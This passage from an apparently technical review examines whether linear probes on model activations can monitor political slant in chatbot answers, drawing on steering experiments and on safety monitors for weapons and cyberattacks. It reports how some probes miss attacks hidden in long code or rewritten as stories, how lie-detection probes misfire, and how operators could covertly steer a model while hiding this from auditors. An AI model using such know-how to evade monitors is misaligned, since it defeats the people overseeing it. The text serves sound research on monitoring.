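Kim and colleagues read the first column as a possible conservative skew in Mistral, and the second as a sign that its essays contain about twice the diversity of perspectives. Both readings are uncertain, because an offset could produce the higher average and noisier activations could produce the wider spread. We also can't tell from these figures whether any essay was one-sided. A model that wrote 45 wholly liberal essays and 45 wholly conservative ones could have the same average and spread as a model that wrote 90 balanced ones.

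No published study appears to have compared token scores with careful ratings of the same essays, passage by passage. Hu and colleagues tested their probes on ready-made statements. Zhang, who describes the earlier work as passive monitoring, went on to steer models and score images. Tam came closest, comparing probe scores with the text of answers to 84 prompts, but used one score per prompt and did not score the words of the answer.

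### From token scores to one-sidedness

Even a perfect token score leaves the problem of summarising an answer. The obvious summary is the average, and it works badly. Take three short answers of four sentences each, with one score per sentence after subtracting the offset:

| Answer | Sentence scores | Mean | Sentences left / right | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | −0.4, −0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 50% / 50% | 0.4 |
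| Bland | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% / 0% | 0 |
| One-sided | −0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | −0.2 | 75% / 25% | −0.4 |

The mean score is the same for an answer that argues both sides and an answer that argues neither. It identifies the one-sided answer here only because that answer is short and its sentences are equally strong. Twelve neutral sentences of background at the start would shrink the mean from −0.2 to −0.05. One strong sentence can also cancel several mild ones. Scores of −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.6 average zero, although three of the four sentences favour the left.

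The share of text on each side handles these cases better. Among the sentences that take a side, the one-sided answer and the answer with one strong sentence both stay 75% left, however much neutral background is added. The share needs a neutral band, for example from −0.1 to 0.1, so that tiny scores count for neither side. It also needs the right offset, because a leftover offset of 0.15 on every score would make the bland answer count as four right-leaning sentences.

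The closing passage carries information that the share leaves out, because an answer can favor one side in its conclusion. But flagging answers by their closing passage alone would cause many false alarms. The two-sided answer ends at 0.4 only because the right's case came second, and Mistral's essays on immigration and gun control also end with the conservative side. A better warning sign is a return to one side after the answer has covered both, as in the abortion essay. If a probe scored that essay's two liberal sentences at −0.4, its conservative sentence at 0.4 and its three legal sentences at zero, the mean would be about −0.07. Two thirds of the sentences that take a side would be on the left, and the essay would end at −0.4 after the conservative sentence.

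A monitor should therefore report at least the share of words on each side, the amount of text that takes any side, and the score of the ending. No study has tested which combination best matches readers' judgements. Using the share also means defining a neutral answer as one that gives each side equal space. By that standard the climate essay leans left, with roughly 63% of its words on the left and 37% on the right, so the operator would have to set a different target for questions of fact.

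### Setting the thresholds

A threshold at zero would label balanced answers as right-leaning on at least one model. Tam's probe gave Republican tweets an average score of 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086, so zero separates the two parties' tweets well. But the same model's answers to the 84 prompts averaged 0.169, further right than the average Republican tweet, and almost all scored above zero, even though Tam judged them balanced. Much of this offset seems to come from the tweet data and from formal style. Whatever its source, the operator has to measure the offset on answers that people accept as balanced, then measure slant relative to it.

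Thresholds don't carry over between models. If the essay readings in Kim and colleagues' three models are roughly bell-shaped, a threshold of 0.5 in each direction would flag about 45% of Mistral's readings but only 16% of Llama-2's.

Thresholds set equally far to the left and right of zero can also flag the two sides at different rates. Tam's scores vary more among Republican tweets (standard deviation 0.097) than among Democratic ones (0.073). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, thresholds at −0.2 and 0.2 would flag about 11% of the Republican tweets and 6% of the Democratic ones. A monitor that flagged one party's language almost twice as often would look partisan. The operator should choose the two thresholds so that the error rates match, which requires human ratings of left-leaning and right-leaning answers.

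The operator still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra detection. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates. The weights were 5 for missed attacks, 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

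Cunningham and colleagues instead fixed the share of conversations that their classifiers could flag. For most comparisons, they set each threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A slant monitor could use the same approach to flag only as many answers as reviewers can check. This would limit the reviewers' workload but would not make the flags more accurate, and if slant is rare, most flagged answers could still be balanced.

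### Warnings before the answer is finished

Scoring during generation would let an operator act before the user has read the whole answer. This is clearly useful for weapons, because a dangerous instruction stays dangerous whatever comes after it, so the system can stop the answer at the first high-confidence alarm. But later text can balance a one-sided passage. A monitor that stopped Mistral's immigration essay halfway would have left the user with a one-sided answer.

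Cunningham and colleagues had labels for whole conversations but needed a score at every token. Two answers can share a harmless opening before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score throughout that opening, since half of the answers that begin this way are harmful. The team therefore weighted each token in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's smoothed score for harm and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. Tokens that look harmless then have almost no influence on training, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

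This method depends on harmful answers containing something that harmless ones lack, but a one-sided answer may not contain anything that a balanced one lacks. Every sentence in the first half of the immigration essay also appears in the complete, balanced essay. The half-essay is one-sided because the second half is missing, and no way of training a token score can detect missing text. The monitor has to detect it when combining the scores.

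If the length of an answer is known, a warning can still come somewhat before the answer ends. In an eight-sentence answer whose first six sentences all favour the left, at least 75% of the sentences will favour the left whatever the last two contain. An operator could also hold back the end of an answer, check what share of the sentences favours each side, and have the model add the missing side before sending it. A stated opinion would justify an earlier warning than uneven coverage would, but the probe would first have to distinguish endorsing a view from reporting one.

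The earliest warning of a slanted answer would come from scoring the prompt, before the model writes anything. Tam offers some evidence for this from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The unfinished sentence "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." scored 1.253, and the model completed it in the voice of that conservative think tank. "The ACLU fights for..." scored −0.500, and the completion used "we" for the civil liberties group. But these prompts name organisations with well-known politics, so the scores add little to what a reader could guess. Tam also cautions that the probe came from the instruction-trained version of the model, so its scores on the base version may not have a partisan meaning. The instruction-trained version gave balanced answers to all 84 prompts, so there were no slanted answers to predict.

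A probe is therefore only modestly faster than a text judge that rates finished answers. Better reasons to use a probe are that it takes less compute and can cover more answers. A text judge requires running another language model on each answer, so an operator might rate only a sample. A probe could score every answer and mark the passages that moved the score, and the operator could then use the judge only on suspicious answers.

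### Cost, long inputs and unfamiliar data

The weapons monitor for Claude works this way. A linear probe scores each exchange as the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. If a slant probe also flagged 5.5% of answers, a text judge would have to read about one answer in 18.

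Probes need far less computation than separate classifiers. The same team estimates that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with only four billion parameters. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its whole system adds about 1% to the computation, down from 23.7% for the previous system. An earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

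Combining the weapons probe with a separate classifier also improved accuracy. The probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the probe and the classifier could correct some of each other's mistakes. A slant probe and a text judge might complement each other too, but only if the information the probe adds is political. The weapons probe also raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers on harmless scientific questions. A slant monitor with the equivalent fault would flag neutral answers because their topic is political.

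Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, accept the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and use their second stage, a language model, only for scores in between. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of Flash's cost, although the margins of error were wide. For slant, it would be safer to send high-scoring answers to the language model as well, until someone has shown that an extreme probe score reliably means an extreme answer.

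Their results on long inputs show how much the method of combining token scores matters. The team trained probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts approaching a million tokens, made by burying a request in computer code:

| Method | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
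| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| More complex probe, highest 10-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean failed because harmless code outweighed the attack. Taking the highest moving average fixed this, but a long text offers many chances for a stray peak. The more complex probe handled both problems well. It passes the activations through a small neural network and learns which tokens in each window to weight most heavily.

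Political answers are usually far shorter, but a loaded sentence at the end of a long factual answer also barely changes the mean. One sentence at −0.4 among twenty moves it by only 0.02. The cyberattack solution of taking the highest score would not work here, because a balanced essay has a strongly partisan passage on each side. In the four-sentence examples above, the most extreme score has a magnitude of 0.4 in both the two-sided and the one-sided answer. A slant monitor can use windows to find partisan passages, but it then has to compare how much partisan text each side has.

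Training on long prompts also worked in the cyberattack study, but it cost 22 times as much. Other kinds of unfamiliar data remained difficult. The more complex probe in the table missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 21%. No method was best on every kind of data, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a good design and varied training examples.

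The change of material would be bigger for the political probes, from lawmakers' names and tweets to tables, summaries, advice and long conversations. A monitor's builders should therefore train it on many kinds of chatbot answers and test it on topics and formats left out of training. The probe's weights also fit only the activations of the model version it was trained on, so after every model update the operator would have to refit the probe, measure the offset again and reset both thresholds.

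## Steering experiments: does the measured direction shape the text?

An accurate probe may read information that the model does not use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add the probe's direction to the model's activations while it generates text, then check whether the slant of the text changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this method, called steering, as a causality test for probes.

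A monitor could work even if the direction it measures has no causal effect on the text. But a direction that affects the model's wording seems more likely to keep matching the text on new topics than one that only correlated with party labels in the training data.

### Adding a direction to the activations

Kim and colleagues steer a model by replacing the output x of an attention head with

x′ = x + α·σ·θ

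Here θ is the list of probe weights for that head, σ is an estimate of how much the head's activations normally vary, and α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes left and a positive one pushes right. The team applies the push at every token the model writes, in the 16 to 96 heads that best predict lawmakers' ideology.

Steering changes the probe score whatever the model writes, because θ·x′ = θ·x + α·σ·‖θ‖². A higher score on a steered answer is therefore not evidence that the answer leans right. Testing that requires judging the text itself, which Kim and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

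### Essays on nine issues

Each prompt asked for a statement on an issue and began the answer with "Regarding [issue], I believe that". The team combined nine issues, three models, six settings for the number of heads steered and seven steering strengths (α) from −30 to 30, which gave 1,134 essays. The correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 in Llama-2 when they steered 64 or more heads, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna.

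Based on the squared correlations, the push accounts for about 37% of the variation in ratings for Llama-2 and roughly 15% for the other two models. Some of the remaining variation probably comes from the issues, since a model can start from a different position on each. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion.

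The effect is clearest in the immigration essays. At α = −20, Llama-2 wrote about "systemic injustices" and the struggle for immigrant rights. At α = 20, it wrote that immigration should be based on merit, and on liberty "rather than on the principles of socialism or globalism". When steered to the right on same-sex marriage, the model contradicted itself, writing first that people should be able to marry someone of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

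The ADVANCE Act, a US law that supports nuclear energy, is the most interesting case for monitoring framing. It passed after Llama-2's training data ends, so the team put a list of facts about it in the prompt. The model supported the law whether it was steered left or right, but its reasons changed. It wrote about marginalised communities and the climate crisis when steered left, and about energy security and dependence on Russia and China when steered right. A questionnaire would miss this kind of slant because the stated position stayed the same. The correlation was 0.479 for this law and 0.470 for a 2023 car workers' strike, but each figure is based on only 21 essays, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.05 to 0.75.

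Steering left also produced much longer essays on gun control and climate change, so the direction affects more than politics. Steering Llama-2's heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540, whereas steering those in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022, even though one of the ten most predictive heads is in layer 26, with a rank correlation of 0.840 with lawmakers' scores. Evidently, a head that predicts ideology very well can still be useless for steering, perhaps because so few layers remain to act on the change.

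Strong steering also makes the text incoherent. With α beyond ±30, each of the three models produced coherent essays less than 40% of the time. At α = −50, Mistral's essay on abortion turned into repetitions of "or are not able to work".

### Reversed stances and invented quotations

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by pushing its residual stream at layer 18 along the direction fitted on congressional tweets. Each push was 15% to 30% of the length of the activation. Most of the 150 prompts were unfinished sentences on contested issues.

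Steering reversed the stance of some completions. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with an argument for "a more equitable and effective" system when steered left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. In other completions, the stance stayed the same but the wording or sources changed. The model argued against repealing Obamacare when steered in either direction, quoting a Democratic senator in one case and citing medical associations in the other.

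The model also invented quotations. It attributed the "nightmare" line, with a made-up estimate of the tax increase, to Mo Brooks, a real Republican congressman. When steered left on other prompts, it attributed invented statements to Anthony Fauci and Senator Debbie Stabenow. Tam concludes that the direction carries information about who speaks for each side. This fits the evidence that political probes respond to well-known names.

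Steering along the direction changed the model's answers to some prompts with no obvious politics. When asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Tam found that steering did not affect answers about which car to buy or how to power a home.

This evidence is hard to weigh because Tam does not report how many of the 150 completions changed sides, or have anyone rate them without knowing the direction of the push. Some of the printed examples go against the direction of the push. When pushed left on enlarging the Supreme Court, an idea mainly associated with Democrats, the model called it a "grave threat" to democracy and attributed the phrase to Barack Obama. When pushed right, it explained that a law creating 13 seats would be constitutional. The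 examples also leave out the model's unsteered completions, so it is unclear how much of the invented content the steering caused. A small model that continues a sentence in the style of a news article may well invent a quotation without any push.

### Slant that remains without the direction

Tam also removed the direction by replacing the activation h with h − (ω·h)ω, where ω is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. The result has no component along ω. If the direction carried all of the model's slant, the text should have become neutral.

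Removing the direction sometimes produced neutral text. "Bernie Sanders represents" led to a plain description of the senator's job. But "Medicare for All would" continued with the conservative framing "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and the completion about repealing Obamacare leaned left. Removal sets the probe score to zero by construction at the layer where it is applied, so a monitor using this probe there would have scored both slanted completions as neutral.

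Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true. The model may have a general leftward lean spread through its weights. Partisanship may occupy several directions, of which the probe found only the main one. Later layers may also rebuild the signal from other information. The first can't fully explain the result, since a general leftward lean wouldn't produce a conservative line about Medicare. Fitting a new probe to the layers after the removal would test the third, because the probe should find little if the signal were gone.

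*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the second explanation. The researchers trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four models on one topic at a time. They looked for neurons, the individual units of the small networks in each layer, whose activations differed most between the two versions. About 4.35% of neurons differed on all six topics, and about 0.65% differed only on particular topics. Copying the first group's activations from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers right on every topic. Copying the activations of neurons specific to one topic mainly moved answers on that topic. A probe with one direction could easily miss slant that is specific to one issue, so a monitor would need testing on each issue separately.

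### Judging, voting and rewriting

Zhang used the lawmaker probes to steer three models on tasks other than writing opinions. In the first task, the models labeled statements as leaning liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the 240 statements in the voices of 40 lawmakers. The table gives the correlation between the steering and the average label. A negative value means steering the model left made it label more statements conservative.

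| Model | 8 heads pushed | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

These figures look far stronger than those for the essays, but each is based on only seven averages, one for each steering strength. They measure how steadily the labels moved, so a small, steady change would score as well as a large one.

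Pushing Llama-2 toward one side made it label more statements as leaning the other way, as a person might after their own views had shifted. Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite and labelled more statements liberal when pushed left. Zhang thinks this model does not distinguish its own leaning from the leaning it detects in a statement. A simpler possibility is that the push makes the word "liberal" more likely. The sign of the effect in Llama 3.1 also changed between 16, 32 and 64 heads, which could not have been predicted from the probe's accuracy.

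The second task asked the models who a liberal or a conservative would vote for, Biden or Trump. For the liberal, they almost always answered Biden, however strongly Zhang steered them. For the conservative, Llama 3.1's answers shifted in the direction of the steering, Qwen's barely changed, and Llama-2 answered Biden more often when steered right. Zhang suggests that how the models represent voting depends on things other than the measured direction, such as social identity, or that safety training counteracts the steering. The prompt also states the voter's ideology, which almost determines the answer, so this task is a weak test of whether the direction affects slant.

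The third task is the closest to what a monitor would be used for. Llama-2 had to rewrite the 240 statements neutrally, starting with the words "Here's a neutral version of the text". When steered left, it added phrases such as "systemic oppression" to a statement on transgender students. Steering it right made the rewrites more conservative, though the example on transgender students became incoherent toward the end. In both cases the model presented slanted text as neutral, so a monitor should measure the answer itself rather than rely on the model's description of it.

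### Steering in other languages

Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on the Political Compass Test. They used the difference between the average activations for conservative and liberal statements as the direction, rather than probe weights, and added it to 256 attention heads, a quarter of the total. In English, the answers moved the intended way for all 11 wordings of the prompt. The same English directions also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

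But the model often stopped giving valid answers in languages other than English. The table shows the average number of refusals or irrelevant replies to the test's 62 propositions at α = 25.

| Language | No push | Pushed conservative | Pushed liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

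When more than half of the Turkish answers are missing, the compass position depends only on the propositions the model still answered. At α = 30, Romanian also loses more than half of its answers in both directions. Only the English and Slovenian shifts avoid this problem, although Slovenian loses 11.5 answers at α = 30 when the model is steered in the liberal direction. Gurgurov and colleagues suspect that the model had less training text in some languages.

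Another cause could be that political directions differ between languages. *Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) argues that they do, and that earlier steering methods wrongly assumed a shared direction. The researchers rotate each language's activations to match the English ones before steering, and steer less strongly when the model is uncertain. In 7-billion-parameter Mistral and DeepSeek models, this brought compass scores closer to the centre with little loss of quality. If they are right, a slant probe fitted in English would need a similar correction before anyone used it on Turkish answers.

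### From an artificial push to an ordinary answer

These experiments make it unlikely that the measured direction has no effect on the text's slant. Pushes of equal size in opposite directions usually produced text with opposite slants, whereas disruption alone would probably have had a similar effect both times. But a monitor reads unaltered activations, and the pushes were much larger than any natural variation. Gurgurov and colleagues scaled theirs by the standard deviation of activations along the direction, so α = 25 moved each head's activations by 25 standard deviations.

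Steering experiments on other tasks show why the size of the push matters. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered Qwen to put verbs in the past tense and Llama to translate English into Spanish. The effective pushes were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical change in activations when the model did the task unaided. At that size, they produced 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the correct activations at every later layer, but less than 2% when shrunk to the natural size.

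The same team also tried other directions at the same strength. In Llama these did almost nothing useful, but in Qwen three of them worked at least as well as the intended one. None of the political studies reports a comparison with random or unrelated directions of equal size. That comparison would be easy to add, as would a test of pushes no larger than the differences between a model's ordinary left-leaning and right-leaning answers.

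Measuring a property and changing it can also require different directions. Suppose that slant raises only the first of two numbers in an activation, while the topic raises or lowers both by the same amount. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the topic's effect. Pushing along that probe's direction would also lower the second number, which slant does not affect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best probing and steering directions differed in this way for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The best steering direction was closer to the plain difference between averages than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

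How well a direction steers text is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe's scores are accurate. Even if pushing along the probe's direction reliably changed essays, a famous name could still distort the score of a neutral sentence. Conversely, in Tam's second paper, pushing along single political features moved the probe score while the chat model's text stayed balanced.

A designer might prefer a probe that both measures and steers reasonably well. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. This improved steering considerably and lowered median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Nobody has tried it on political slant in long answers. Researchers could check any slant probe more directly by feeding steered essays back into the unmodified model as ordinary text. If the probe then ranked the essays as careful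 readers do, it would be responding to their content rather than to the steering.

### Steering as a way to add slant

Steering can test a monitor, but it can also produce the slant that the monitor is meant to catch. Kim and colleagues warn that companies could use steering to give deliberately biased answers without public debate. Gurgurov and colleagues want it used only for alignment and for research on reducing bias, and they want operators to tell users when a product relies on it.

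Anyone who runs a model with public weights could add such a push at every token. It needs no retraining or hidden instruction, so an auditor who obtained the operator's full prompt would find nothing unusual. A probe on the running system might show the push as a constant shift in its scores, but an operator who added it secretly would have little reason to let an auditor read the activations.

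## Cases where the probe reading and the text disagree

A monitor reads a probe direction without steering the model along it, so its scores are useful only if they match the text the model writes on its own. In two published cases, they seem not to match. In one, a chat model's answers looked balanced, but its probe scores were further right than the average Republican tweet's. In the other, Mistral's token scores leaned right, but an automated judge rated the model's opinions as liberal. Both comparisons have gaps, which matter as much for a monitor as the mismatches do.

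### Balanced answers and right-leaning scores

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version only predicts how a text continues. The chat version has also had alignment training, in which developers use people's preferences between answers to make a model more helpful and less harmful. Tam gave both versions the same 84 unfinished sentences, some about disputed policies ("Abortion access in America should be...") and others about history, science or everyday matters such as how to cook a steak.

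The base version took sides, calling abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and writing that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The chat version called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and gave arguments for and against, and it described the Medicare proposal without judging it. The two versions gave similar advice on cooking steak.

Tam scored each prompt with the probe fitted on congressional tweets:

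| Probe score | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The chat version's scores are much closer together than the base version's. One prompt, about the Heritage Foundation, accounts for much of the base version's range, but without it the standard deviation would still be about 0.20.

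The chat version's average score is about twice the Republican tweets' average of 0.080, so raising the threshold above zero would not solve the problem. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a threshold of 0.2 would flag about a third of these prompts but only 11% of the Republican tweets.

### Which token the scores describe

Tam took one score per prompt but does not say at which token. The probe was built from the last token of each tweet, so the scores probably come from the last token of each prompt. If so, they describe the model's state before it began to answer. The 0.169 would then be a score for the prompts, and nobody has reported how the probe would score the text of the balanced answers.

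The choice of token might also explain some of the narrowing. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. If Tam used these markers, the last token was the same for all 84 prompts in the chat version, but in the base version it was the end of each sentence. Scores taken at an identical token would probably vary less, whatever effect alignment training had. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reads its probe at the end-of-turn marker because that marker is the same in every example and has little meaning of its own.

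Scoring both versions at the last word of each prompt would test this explanation. Scoring every word of the answers would be even more useful for a monitor.

### What the offset consists of

A probe score is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning by itself. To find out what produced the 0.169, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

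Tam trained the autoencoder on the tweets' activations at layer 18, with 32,768 features, of which it could use only 64 at a time. It approximates an activation h as

h ≈ c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and c is a constant that the autoencoder adds for every text. Multiplying each part by the probe's direction splits the score into pieces:

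| Part of the average score | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error (what the autoencoder fails to reproduce) | 0.013 | 8% |

On a typical prompt, about 34 features push the score right by a total of 0.232 and about 30 push it left by 0.191, so they nearly cancel. Feature 32143 contributes the most on every prompt except the one about steak, adding about 0.03. The 20 tweets that activate it most cover unrelated subjects, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan, election reform and fentanyl, but they share numbered points, cited sources and a formal tone. Republicans wrote 18 of them. Tam concludes that the feature tracks a style that alignment training encourages, and that this style raises the score only because more Republicans used it in the tweet data.

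That is plausible, but it explains only a small part of the offset. Tam credits the feature with 79% of the feature contributions, but this is a share of the small total left after rightward and leftward contributions cancel. The feature supplies about 14% of the rightward push and less than a fifth of the 0.169 offset. The interpretation of the feature also rests on 20 tweets, and a few accounts could have written most of them.

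The constant, 0.114, cannot be where the average congressional tweet falls on the probe's scale, although Tam describes it that way. The average of all the tweets must lie between the two party averages, −0.086 and 0.080. An autoencoder's constant is a baseline to which the features add, and it doesn't have to equal any average.

The prompts scored 0.089 higher than the Republican tweets. The constant is also the same for both, so the whole gap must come from the features and the error. These add up to about −0.034 for the Republican tweets, which average 0.080, and about 0.055 for the prompts. Even if the formal-style feature were never active in Republican tweets, it would account for only about a third of the gap, and the rest is still unexplained.

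Tam also picked out five features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Biden and progressive advocacy. None was active in the chat version on any of the 84 prompts. This is some evidence that the offset is not a hidden partisan opinion. But the autoencoder sets all but the 64 strongest features to zero, so a weak political signal would look the same as none. The feature labels are also imprecise. A feature that responds to tweets about social justice, abortion and guns was active in the base version on prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

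### Pushing single features

To test whether these features affect the text, Tam added their directions to the activations while both versions completed 12 of the prompts. The test covered two political features, three that seem to track style, and the probe's whole direction. Tam added each direction at five strengths, including zero, which produced 360 texts per version.

The strongest push along the anti-Biden feature led the base version to call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat version wrote that they were "designed to promote diversity, equity, and inclusion". When Tam pushed along the progressive feature, the base version called the programmes a moral imperative. The chat version again described them, but this time mentioned "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalised groups. Tam calls this a subtle framing shift and considers the text non-partisan, but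 a slant monitor would need to detect such a shift.

By construction, the anti-Biden push raised the probe score by 1.46 in both versions, almost nine times the distance between the two party averages. A monitor reading that layer after the push would have reported extreme right-wing slant, even though the text was a plain description of a government programme.

Both of Tam's studies are consistent with alignment training weakening the connection between the model's partisan structure and the text it writes. Tam's conclusion that training leaves the structure in place but cuts the connection is too strong. In the earlier steering study, Tam reversed this same chat version's stance on Medicare for All by pushing it along the probe's whole direction. The newer study includes the whole direction as a control but prints none of the resulting text.

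Other parts of the argument need more support. The comparison relies on a probe fitted only to the chat version, no independent raters judged whether the answers were balanced, and the study covers only one model, which has eight billion parameters. Tam notes that other developers train their models differently and expects a model such as Grok, which has a distinctive editorial voice, to give different results.

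The study supports the smaller conclusion that, in this model, a probe score well above zero can come just before an answer that looks balanced.

### Mistral's essays and Mistral's opinions

The other mismatch comes from two experiments by Kim and colleagues. Mistral's essays on divisive topics had an average token score of 0.143, which suggested a conservative skew. But in the steering experiment, GPT-4o rated the statements that each of the three models wrote without steering, including Mistral's, as liberal on average.

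In the rating instructions that Kim and colleagues print for GPT-4o, 7 means "strongly liberal", but in their plot low numbers mean liberal. They must have reversed the scale before plotting, because text steered to the right gets higher numbers in the plot and reads as conservative in their examples.

A more important problem is that the probe and the judge assessed different texts. The essay prompts asked Mistral to do things like "summarize the debate" on a topic, while the statements that GPT-4o rated began with "Regarding [issue], I believe that", which calls for an opinion. Mistral could cover a debate evenly and still express liberal views when prompted for an opinion, so the results may not conflict.

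The essay scores may also contain an offset. Kim and colleagues' formula for the probe has no constant term, so neutral words in the middle of an essay need not score zero. If those words average 0.143 in Mistral, the apparent skew disappears, and if they average more, the essays lean left.

The team has published its data and code, so someone could easily check this by running the probe on the opinion statements and having people rate the essays. Until then, the Mistral case is a reason to measure the offset, but it does not show that the probe was wrong.

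### Five ways a score can mislead

The published mismatches involve an offset, but a probe can also be wrong about particular answers. Five kinds of error seem likely in a chatbot. For some of them, the evidence comes from probes that detect lies or factual mistakes. That evidence shows how a linear probe can fail, but it doesn't give error rates for political slant.

Tam suspects that the probe is responding to register, the style of a text apart from its politics. A numbered list of arguments for and against a carbon tax could score as right-leaning because of its format. The best controlled test of register comes from medicine. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to recognise correct answers to exam questions written in textbook prose. They then tested the probes on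 the same kind of material rewritten as patients' language, clinical notes and casual posts. The AUC fell by 0.095 on average. Testing on two other collections of exam questions lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21.

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so adding the same amount to every score would leave it unchanged. Subtracting a constant therefore cannot repair the losses that Mishra and colleagues found. When a slant probe trained on tweets is used on chatbot answers, both the style and the source of the text change, so its builders should expect some loss of accuracy as well as a constant shift in its scores.

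A probe's reading can reflect topic rather than slant when one party talks about a subject more than the other does. Republicans wrote 29 of the 30 tweets that most strongly activated the feature for crime and inflation in Tam's autoencoder, so a probe could score an answer as right-leaning even if it only states last month's inflation rate.

Quotes and summaries are harder to handle. A fair summary of a speech against gun control will contain the speech's arguments and some of its vocabulary. When Kim and colleagues ran their probe on the immigration essay, it responded to views that the essay only reported. Such a reading helps identify whose case a passage presents, but it is an error to treat it as the model's own slant.

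Probes for deception make a similar mistake. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of them on Llama 3.3 70B with false statements that deceived nobody, such as an actor's scripted excuse, sarcasm, and answers in a game where every answer must be wrong. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of these as deceptive, but fewer than 36% of the cases where the model was paraphrasing or translating someone else's lie. If slant probes behave the same way, reciting a partisan speech will cause more false alarms than summarising it. The difference could be smaller for slant, though, since a summary keeps the political content the probe is meant to detect.

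Role-play can cause two problems. If a user asks for a debate speech in the voice of a socialist mayor, a strongly left score is correct, but the monitor should not count it against the model because the user asked for the slant. If the model plays a partisan character but gives a neutral answer, such as the date of an election, the score may reflect the character rather than the answer. The lawmaker probe seems especially prone to this second problem because Kim and colleagues fitted it on prompts that asked for statements by named politicians.

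Von Klinski and colleagues tested lie-detection probes on three models, which answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, with AUCs up to 0.94. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones came with a character's instructions, so a probe could do well by detecting the instructions alone.

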